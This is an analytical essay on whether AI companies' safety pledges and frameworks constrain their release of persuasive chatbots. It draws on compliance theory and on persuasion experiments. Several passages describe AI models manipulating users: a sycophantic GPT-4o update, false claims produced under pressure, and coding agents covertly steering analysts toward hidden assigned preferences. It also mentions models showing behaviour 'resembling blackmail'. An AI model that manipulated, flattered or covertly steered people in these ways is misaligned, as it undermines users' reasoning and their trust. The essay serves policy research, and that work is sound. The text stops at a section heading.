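# Whether AI Developers' Safety Commitments Constrain Their Release of Persuasive Systems

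## The warnings, the pledges and the products

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train and release general-purpose AI models. Most of them have made safety commitments, which are public statements that they will or will not do something for the sake of safety. Many of these commitments deal with weapons and cyberattacks, and some relate to persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of informing it. For example, a chatbot manipulates a smoker if it gets them to quit by playing on their loneliness, but not if it does so by laying out the evidence. Either kind of persuasion can spread misinformation, which is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone means to spread it.

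Leaders of these companies have publicly warned that their models could manipulate people, and have promised to manage the models' risks. The companies' chatbots now reach more than a billion people a week. People disagree about whether the promises have changed what the companies release.

### The warnings

In 2019, before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for months, partly because it feared misleading content. The worry reached Congress in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator Josh Hawley had read a paper in which language models, adapted to the media a group consumed, predicted the group's answers to opinion surveys. He asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use such predictions to steer voters. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman called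 it one of his "areas of greatest concern" and described the models' more general ability to manipulate, to persuade and to supply disinformation in one-to-one conversation. He said he was nervous, with an election due the next year. He thought companies could adopt some policies voluntarily, but that some regulation would also be wise, starting with a rule that people should know when they are talking to an AI.

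Later in the hearing, Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable models, and Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him to say which capabilities should require a licence. Altman wanted to answer in writing, but when pushed to improvise, he said that a model able to persuade, manipulate or influence a person's behaviour or beliefs "would be a good threshold". He also named a model that could help create novel biological agents. An improvised answer deserves somewhat less weight, but he Listed persuasion alongside bioweapons, which few companies have done in their written rules.

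Hawley also feared that AI would intensify the competition for attention that social media companies depend on. Altman answered that OpenAI did not have an advertising business and was not trying to get people to use its products more. He said the company was so short of the chips that run its models that it would prefer less use. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever carry advertising, Altman said "I wouldn't say never", adding that he liked subscriptions. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified alongside Altman, warned that models might manipulate people without anyone intending it. He summed up the big companies' preferred plan as "trust us", and asked why anyone should trust them.

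Altman returned to the subject on 25 October 2023, in a post that the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces. He expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and thought this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". If he is right, persuasion would be among the first of his proposed licensing thresholds that a model crossed. In October 2025, accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover, according to the summary of his Conversations with Tyler interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

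By his next appearance before Congress, in May 2025, the emphasis of his requests to lawmakers had changed. He stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow down American AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. He had raised a related concern in 2023, when he named losing ground to China as a danger of regulation, but that testimony centred on a call for licences.

Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus for its 2026 share sale that its models could show behaviour "resembling blackmail", according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

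### Four kinds of commitment

Companies' safety obligations come in four kinds, which the table lists roughly from loosest to firmest.

| Kind | Who writes it | Who judges compliance | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge to a government | Government and companies together | No outside body has the job, though researchers have scored companies on their record | The signatories |
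| Safety framework | The company | The company, in some cases with outside reviewers | The company |
| Usage policy or model behaviour document | The company | The company | The company |
| Duty set by law | Legislators and regulators | Regulators and courts | Legislators and regulators |

The first big voluntary pledge came two months after Altman's testimony, on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised, among other things, to have staff and outsiders attack new models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to publish reports on what the models can do, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. The promises about particular models apply only to models more powerful than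 any on the market at the time. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered substantially the same ground.

The text of the eight commitments does not mention persuasion. The risks it lists for red-teaming are biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication, and "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination". A company could test for manipulation under that last heading, but none promised to. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitment to mark AI content does not cover writing, so it did not apply to a typed conversation of the kind Altman had described to senators. They also found nothing explicit on how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find that a model was manipulative, publish the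 finding and release the model without breaching any of the commitments.

The pledge that followed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 does deal with release. Sixteen companies initially signed it, including xAI and China's Zhipu. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each of them to publish a safety framework and set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. "In the extreme", a company must not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and assesses whether its models have crossed them. It may later change its approach if it explains the change publicly. The text does not specify which risks count as severe, so the pledge covers persuasion only if a company decides that it should.

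In December 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve safety frameworks then in existence. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. It usually centres on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted nine frameworks with such thresholds and nine with conditions for halting deployment, meaning the release of a model to users or customers. All twelve provided for their own revision. Only two, those of Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA, listed manipulation among the risks they covered, and NVIDIA's was in neither group of nine. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not list manipulation. Some of the language is also loose. xAI, for instance,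 describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

A usage policy tells customers what they may not do with a model, while a behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, sets out how the company wants the model to act. These rules rank as firmer than a framework because they can apply to any conversation, whereas a framework matters mainly when a model nears a threshold, though the company can rewrite them just as freely. Altman described the mechanism to the Senate in 2023, after Senator Amy Klobuchar showed that ChatGPT would write a tweet sending voters to a made-up polling place. According to a Tech Policy Press transcript, he said that the model refuses some requests outright and that the company also watches for anyone producing such tweets in bulk, even where a single one might be acceptable. A usage policy binds the customer first, and restrains the developer only as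 far as the developer enforces it against paying customers.

Law can make a company's own rules binding or add new ones. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with its own framework, which must include thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

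The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on large online platforms and search engines, comes nearer to what Altman described in 2023. Mint's *OpenAI's ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days* reported that the EU designated ChatGPT under the act in August 2026, the first chatbot to be designated. OpenAI must identify and reduce risks to elections, minors and users' mental well-being, among other things, and has until December 2026 to comply.

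### The products and how they earn money

ChatGPT, the largest general chatbot, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), up from the 900 million that CTV News gave for late February. More than 100 million people pay for it through consumer or business plans, and the Plus plan costs $20 a month. Under a flat fee, an extra conversation uses computing power but brings in no direct revenue, which makes sense of Altman's remark that less use would suit OpenAI. But use helps to keep subscribers, and the company now presents it as an achievement. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that people spend four times as much time in ChatGPT as in the next largest AI app. In September it also introduced "dots", agents that run all the time and approach the user unprompted, for example about a calendar change.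 Because dots can start conversations, they have more occasions to influence someone than a product that waits for a question.

Companion features give a chatbot a lasting persona, as a friend, partner or fictional character. xAI offers such characters in its chatbot Grok, and Meta in its social and messaging apps. Companies can charge a subscription for them, or earn advertising revenue if they keep people in an app that shows ads. The user's attachment is much of what the company sells, and it also makes the user easier to sway. Marcus had raised the danger at the 2023 hearing, citing a case in which a chatbot seemed to have played a role in a person's decision to take their own life.

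With advertising, a third party pays to change what the user does. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and now shows them in more than 40 countries to users of the free version and the cheaper Go plan. By August they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue* puts that at only about 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue, but the analytics firm Similarweb estimated that about 26% of ChatGPT's responses carried an advertisement. According to Mint, OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence the chatbot's answers.

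Developers also rent their models to other businesses, which build them into their own products and generally pay by the amount of text the model processes. Anthropic earns most of its money from customers who pay by use. It took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, and by the end of September more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. At OpenAI, business customers supplied more than 40% of revenue earlier in the year. Extra use by these customers directly raises a developer's income, but much of it is coding, research and analysis, which involve little persuasion. However, a sales team, a political consultancy or the maker of a companion app can rent the same model and decide whom it talks to and for what purpose. Developers can also grow without advertising. Anthropic, which has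 kept advertisements out of its chatbot Claude, made $17 billion last quarter against OpenAI's $10 billion, according to Mediasat.

### Two separate questions

The companies' products seem to conflict with their warnings, though the conflict may be only apparent. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes the most widely used chatbot, told senators that manipulation was among his greatest concerns and a fit reason to require a licence. The pledge OpenAI signed two months later did not mention manipulation, and most safety frameworks did not cover it at the end of 2025. Meanwhile, the chatbot has spread to a seventh of humanity, and OpenAI has added a source of income that grows with use. But Altman also told the Senate, in testimony transcribed by Tech Policy Press, that releasing systems while they are still weak gives people and institutions time to find their limits, so someone who believed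 the warnings could still favour release. People also sometimes want a chatbot to persuade them. Dawn Bloxwich, a director at Google DeepMind, gave the University of Birmingham the example of persuading people to drop bad habits or eat better.

Accusations of hypocrisy tend to confuse whether a company means what it says with whether what it says alters its decisions. Executives can worry sincerely about manipulation and still release every model on the day they would have anyway, because a rival is about to launch or because their promise was too vague to stop them. A company might also sign a pledge purely for its reputation, then have to delay a launch because a regulator, a large customer or its own staff hold it to the wording. Private messages and lobbying records can help show whether a company is sincere. Finding out whether a promise altered a decision requires comparing the company's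 launches with what it would have done without the promise.

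## When a commitment constrains a decision

A commitment constrains a release if, without it, the company would have released something else, released earlier or released with fewer safeguards. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) proposed a similar measure for treaties. They judged how demanding a treaty is by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

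A company can make a commitment sincerely and comply with it without being constrained by it, since compliance only requires that its conduct match the text. Even a legally binding commitment may not constrain the company. California's Senate Bill 53 makes a large developer's own safety framework binding, but if the framework permits every release the company has planned, regulators can enforce it fully without changing any of them.

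Suppose a company promises not to release a companion chatbot until tests show that it does not pressure lonely users to keep talking. Sincerity and constraint can combine in four ways:

- The executives are sincere, and the promise constrains them. The chatbot fails the test just before Christmas, the sales team wants to launch anyway, and the executives would have given in if they had had no published promise to point to.
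- The executives are sincere, but the promise does not constrain them. They would have run the same test, and waited for a pass, if they had never promised anything.
- The executives are insincere, and the promise constrains them anyway. They made it to win a contract with a chain of care homes and assumed that nobody would check. The chatbot fails, an employee threatens to tell the customer, and the company delays the launch.
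- The executives are insincere, and the promise does not constrain them. They wanted good publicity and picked a test that they already knew the chatbot would pass.

Sincere executives who would have delayed the release anyway have done nothing wrong, and their promise may start to matter if less careful people replace them. But the promise didn't cause the safe launch, and anyone who thinks it did may wrongly expect the same promise to constrain a company with other priorities.

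### What a promise costs to keep

Suppose that releasing a model now is worth 100 to a company, and that releasing it after a three-month fix is worth 80, because a rival will have taken some of its customers by then. If the company keeps a promise to make the fix first, it gives up 20. It will keep the promise only if it would lose more than 20 by breaking it, counting customers and staff who leave, fines and anything else its leaders care about.

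The company's decision depends on the loss it expects from breaking its promise. If exposure would mean a loss of 50 and the company puts the chance of exposure at 30%, the expected loss is 15, and the company releases now. At a 50% chance, the expected loss is 25, and the company waits. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, extends protections for whistleblowers and creates ways to report critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Both measures probably raise the chance of exposure, so they could lead a company to keep its promise even if the penalty stays the same.

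The loss from keeping the promise can also change. If a rival announces its own launch, waiting may be worth only 60, which raises the loss from 20 to 40. A promise that was strong enough to delay a release can then stop being strong enough, even if its wording and the penalty stay the same.

If the unfixed model would bring 30 in lawsuits and refunds, releasing it now is worth only 70, so the company would rather wait even without the promise. The same is true if its leaders dislike harming users enough to count the harm as a loss of 30. In both cases the company keeps its promise, but the promise doesn't constrain it. If N is the value of releasing now, L the value of releasing later and c the expected loss from breaking the promise, the promise constrains the company only when 0 < N − L < c. The company would wait anyway if N − L were below zero, and would break its promise if N − L were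 above c.

Downs and colleagues apply the same logic to states. A punishment deters a violation only if the violator loses at least as much from it as it gains from the violation, and that gain may be more or less than the harm to others. A fine scaled to users' injuries could therefore be too small to stop a very profitable release. More demanding promises also need heavier penalties. In their model of two countries that would otherwise charge each other 100% tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

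A good compliance record therefore proves little by itself. Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. States can similarly choose to sign treaties that are easy to comply with, and AI companies have even more freedom because they write many of their commitments themselves.

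Some of the promises AI companies made in the 2023 White House pledge were easy to keep, including one to reward outsiders who report weaknesses in their systems. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that a year later Google, Microsoft and Meta had reward programmes, but these excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the companies, told Transformer that the promise was worded so vaguely that even a programme with many such exclusions "arguably complies".

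### The terms that matter

Whether a commitment can constrain a decision depends largely on its scope, what triggers it, what it then requires, who judges, and how easily the company can rewrite it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how much leeway each of these can leave the company. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the clauses of the April 2025 version by whether they demand, request, encourage or merely allow an action.

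OpenAI's framework calls for systematic evaluation of only three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI development. Coggins and colleagues compared these with a catalogue of 24 kinds of AI risk and found 21, including manipulation, that OpenAI had not prioritised for evaluation. The framework therefore gives nobody at OpenAI grounds to delay a model for being manipulative, however strict its other terms are.

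The framework requires extra measures only once a model is found to have reached "High" or "Critical" capability in one of the three areas. OpenAI dropped the lower levels, "low" and "medium", from this version because they had played no part in its work. Coggins and colleagues read that as encouragement to release medium-level models. This seems a stretch, since OpenAI only removed levels it wasn't using. But a model can still become a good deal more dangerous before it reaches "High", without triggering any extra requirements.

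Once a model reaches the trigger, an internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend safeguards, which it should try to keep "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A fixed three-month delay would be much harder to satisfy cheaply than such safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group, can reject its recommendations and can decide without it. The board's safety committee oversees these decisions and the board can reverse them, but the chief executive, who is in charge of earning revenue, is the first to judge whether OpenAI must give it up.

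OpenAI can rewrite the framework, which also includes an exception. If a rival releases a system with High or Critical capability, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards in that area. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions limit OpenAI somewhat, but the exception becomes available just when delaying a release is likely to hurt OpenAI most.

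Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework guarantees no reduction in risk, which is correct as a reading of its text. But a chief executive who is allowed to overrule the safety group might still decide not to, because researchers could resign or talk to the press. If the harm from that would exceed the gain from the release, the framework would constrain the release despite its wording.

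### Rewritten rules and convenient rules

Suppose a company has a rule that any model above a certain test score must go through the three-month fix. As its new model approaches that score, the company raises the threshold and releases on schedule. The company has complied with the rule, but the rule did not constrain the release, because the company would have done the same without it. A commitment's strength depends on how much the company would be harmed by the least damaging way to escape it. If openly breaking the promise would do the company 50 units of harm but rewriting it would do only 5, through bad press, the promise will not stop the company when it stands to gain 20 by escaping it. Companies can revise their own safety frameworks, so the less damaging option is usually available.

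A rewritten rule can still have some effect. If the company has to add a monitoring system to persuade its safety staff to accept the new threshold, the old rule has led to a safeguard that would otherwise be missing. The company may have had a good reason for the change, such as discovering that the test measured something harmless. That reason matters for judging whether the company was sincere, but the rule still did not delay the release.

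A rule that coincides with commercial interest is harder to classify. Suppose a company that sells coding tools to banks promises never to offer romantic companions. It has no such product and its customers would dislike one, so the promise doesn't affect its decisions. A few years later, the banks have moved to a cheaper supplier and companions look lucrative. If the company still holds back because of its promise, the promise now constrains it. Its earlier compliance was weak evidence of how it would behave now, because keeping the promise had never required it to give anything up.

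The commercial interest may also come from the promise. Perhaps the banks chose this company partly because it had promised not to launch companions, and would leave if it broke that promise. The company would then seem merely to follow its interests in each later decision, even though without the promise the company might have had different customers and launched companions years ago. The comparison therefore has to include a company that never made the promise, as well as the same company dropping it on the day of release.

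### From policy to practice to result

Organisation theorists call it "decoupling" when an organisation's policies have little connection with what it does. The idea goes back to a 1977 paper by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued that organisations often adopt formal structures to look legitimate while their daily work follows practical needs. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two forms. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but doing so does little to achieve the policy's goal.

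In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area about strategic planning and found both forms of decoupling. Some charities had plans that they did not put into practice because they lacked the will or capacity. Others planned routinely, but their planning was not closely tied to their mission.

AI companies' practices sometimes differ from their policies. Transformer reported that, a year after the White House pledge, Microsoft and Meta did not appear to be testing for self-replication (a model's ability to copy itself), one of the risks the pledge lists. Meta said it did not test for self-replication specifically but did assess its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously.

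Research on other industries suggests caution in treating a gap between a developer's safety commitments and its practice as proof of bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that policy and practice diverged for different reasons in companies under identical pressures. Some companies let this happen on purpose, while in others the gap emerged from local decisions that nobody had coordinated across the firm.

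Means–ends decoupling is harder to see from outside. A company can label every image its models produce while its chatbot misleads voters in text conversations. Testing can also be too rushed to be of much use. Transformer quotes an OpenAI whistleblower who told the Washington Post that the company planned the launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI did test the model, but reportedly squeezed the internal tests into a week.

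*From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, a research review by Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), reports that organisations tend to put more effort into carrying out their policies when outsiders monitor them more closely, and that the gap then shifts from policy and practice to means and ends. If AI developers respond the same way, laws like SB 53 should lead to fewer skipped tests, but perhaps also to more tests that companies perform dutifully and learn little from. Such tests can still constrain companies. A company that delays a model for three months to run a test that cannot detect manipulation has given up 20, and its users are no safer.

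### What the White House scores measure

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most detailed check on the White House pledge in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge, and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

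The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest with 13.3%. The table gives the results by commitment for the four signatories most relevant here (xAI did not sign).

| Commitment | All 16 companies | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
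| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Rewards for outside reports of flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
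| Securing model weights | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. The companies' average score for securing them is 17% in the study's abstract but 23% based on its detailed results. The difference comes from Palantir, which is listed with no points in the abstract but full marks in the detailed results.

These scores are an imperfect measure of compliance, and they are weak evidence of whether the commitments constrained companies' decisions. The highest average, for marking sound and images, is high partly because many of the companies make no models that produce either, and so satisfied the indicators "vacuously", as Wang and colleagues put it. The eight that do make such models averaged 83.9%. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces.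 A company with a new product to sell would presumably describe what the product can do even without a pledge.

Low scores are equally hard to interpret. Public reporting was the only one of the eight commitments that required companies to publish anything, so a company could have tightened its security because of the pledge, not disclosed it, and scored zero. A company that partly kept a demanding promise may also have changed its conduct more than one that fully kept an easy promise.

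Timing is another problem. Wang and colleagues supplemented their manual search with an automated search for relevant actions companies had taken since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed. A company that was already red-teaming its models would earn the same point as one that started because of the pledge.

The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Political scientists call it screening when a commitment attracts those who would have behaved that way anyway. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied screening using an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting current-account payments, such as those for imports. Beth Simmons had estimated that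 accepting the rule made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein's estimate, which accounted for the conditions that led countries to sign, was 13 points.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that most of the difference came from other choices in von Stein's statistical model. With those held fixed, allowing for screening lowered the largest estimate only from 16.4 points to 12.9. They also argued that a treaty can screen and constrain at once, because a government that signs in good faith may later be tempted to break its word, and having signed gives it more to lose by doing so. In their view, even improvements a country makes before signing can be an effect of the treaty, if the country makes them to be sure it can comply. By the same reasoning, some of the companies' work in early 2023 might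 have been partly due to the pledge they were about to sign.

The IMF debate drew on data from many countries, some of which had not accepted the rule, and the estimates still differed by a factor of two. The White House pledge has only 16 signatories, and few comparable companies stayed out. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require companies to report, perhaps after six months, what they did about each commitment, so that outsiders can better judge whether the commitments changed the companies' behavior. Because these would be self-reports, they would be more useful if each company also had to publish its existing practices and release plans before signing.

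## Persuasion, manipulation and how persuasive released models are

A promise about persuasion can constrain a release only if people can tell when a product violates it. Violations are hard to identify because a chatbot can influence someone in several overlapping ways.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to replace her gas boiler with a heat pump. The chatbot informs her if it only sets out the costs and drawbacks of both. It persuades her if it argues for the heat pump and convinces her. It manipulates her if it gets her to order one by suggesting that a good mother wouldn't burn gas, and it deceives her if it invents a government grant. It flatters her if it congratulates her on having already chosen a pump that is too big for her house.

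*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), likewise treats manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, and deception as the kind of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. On this account, manipulation wrongs people even if it fails or happens to benefit them.

Other sources define these terms differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. A company's promise never to release a manipulative model would therefore mean different things under different definitions.

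### Hard cases

If a chatbot talks a man out of believing that airliners spray chemicals on cities by answering his reasons with evidence, it persuades him fairly. Shaming him out of the belief would be manipulation, even though he would end up with the same true belief. In one arm of *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how AI reduces conspiracy beliefs, each participant read a single message from GPT-5.2 tailored to the reasons they had given. A reader can check such a message and reject it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as to drop them.

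A chatbot that overwhelms a voter with claims, some of them false, is harder to classify. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to concentrate on information. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson compares this with the "Gish gallop", a debating tactic of making claims faster than anyone can answer them. In her column, published in Bulgarian by Investor.bg as *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, she writes that the model's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% under that instruction. At that rate, a voter would encounter nine or ten false claims in one conversation.

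This is misinformation. Whether it is also deception depends on whether anyone meant the voter to believe the falsehoods, and a model that makes mistakes when pressed to produce facts may not fit that description. The case for calling it manipulation is stronger, because the voter can't examine 25 claims in ten minutes. A campaign that knows the instruction reduces accuracy and gives it anyway is exploiting that limit.

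Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, for example by praising a bad plan. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because the model had become sycophantic. Sycophancy is easy to miss in persuasion experiments because most of them measure whether people move towards a position the researchers chose. A man who is already sure his restaurant will succeed doesn't change his mind when a model agrees with him. Akbulut and colleagues measure whether existing beliefs get stronger, but flattery is not among the eight manipulative tactics they count.

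An experiment by Anthropic falls between the definitions. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, 50 professional analysts evaluated an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative with the help of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. They made four choices of method, each between two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option each agent would favour, and Anthropic did not tell the analysts. The agents had to argue convincingly without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence favoured the other option.

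The analysts chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time. When an agent opposed a view that an analyst already held, the analyst switched in 60% of cases, compared with 6% when the agent agreed. Afterwards, 52% considered the final recommendation more their own than the AI's. This counts as manipulation under the definition in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* because the agents' aim was hidden. It probably doesn't under Google DeepMind's definition, because the agents offered honest arguments that the analysts were competent to judge. Anthropic made the agents' preferences artificially strong, so agents may have less influence in everyday work.

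### Explaining well and persuading

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement before and after, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers told some models only to be as persuasive as possible, and also gave others a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or supplying facts and evidence.

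Supplying facts worked best, moving people by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction. Appeals to moral values did worse than the bare instruction, and giving the model information about the person added less than half a point. Each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. David Rand, a senior author, said in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that models are good at this because they can produce a lot of information and explain it clearly.

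People also want tutors and doctors to be good at presenting facts. Training a model to present fewer facts would make it less persuasive, but also worse at explaining a tax form or the case for a vaccine. The demand "Do not deploy persuasive systems" is therefore unclear. Taken literally, it would rule out every chatbot that explains things well, and a looser reading lets each company decide what the demand forbids.

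Persuading people and explaining things clearly are, however, in part different abilities. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and a good explainer wouldn't give up accuracy to persuade. Persuasiveness also depends on how developers train their models. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's views by 11.8 points and an August 2024 version by 8.6, although the versions were the same size and differed only in post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. By comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power to train a model adds 1.6 points. A developer could therefore promise not to train for persuasion, or to check each new version for an unplanned jump in persuasiveness, without giving up clear explanations.

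Such a promise would have limited effect, because outsiders can also train models to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues built a system that generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

Companies could also tell users what the model is doing, without changing the model. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK who all talked to the same persuasive chatbot. Some saw a card that quoted its instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. The chatbot persuaded these people less, even though its ability to explain had not changed.

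### Which companies' models persuade most

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 people in total. The first, in August 2025, covered a $15 federal minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Some participants chatted with a model that argued for one side, typically for seven turns. Others watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, or saw nothing relevant.

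On immigration, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points and the video advertisement by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved people by 13.6 points. A technical fault left the video for that issue blank, so Chen and colleagues estimated its effect at 5.9 points from an earlier experiment, adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. Every model was more persuasive than the video on both issues. But a seven-turn conversation requires much more attention than a one-minute video, and few voters would take part in one without being paid.

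The second experiment, in November 2025, used newer models, which argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people by 18.7 points on average, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Claude's lead over Grok is fairly well supported. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, it was 6 points with a standard error of about 2. Claude's lead over GPT-5 is much less certain because it depends on the instructions. When Chen and colleagues simply asked the models to persuade, GPT-5 came first with 20.4 points to Claude's 17.4. When they asked for facts and evidence, Claude rose to 20.3 and GPT-5 fell to 11.0.

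That decline also complicates the earlier finding that facts are what persuade. Chen and colleagues copied the information instruction from Hackenburg and colleagues but found no overall advantage for it. Shifts were larger in conversations where the model urged a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, but not in those with more sources and numbers. These correlations may not be causal, because a model may suggest action to people who already seem receptive. Still, they suggest that explaining is less closely tied to persuading in some models than in others.

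Measured persuasiveness does not track a company's reputation for safety. Anthropic scored near the top on the White House pledge, which xAI never signed, yet Anthropic's models were the most persuasive and xAI's were generally the least. Four companies are too few to show that careful developers make more persuasive models. More likely, persuasiveness comes with general skill in conversation, which every developer is trying to improve.

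The models also almost never refused. They argued the assigned side in every conversation of the first experiment and refused only once in the second, when Claude discussed both sides instead. It is hard to call this a safety failure, since a debating student might reasonably ask for a one-sided case about the minimum wage.

### Chatbots against expert humans

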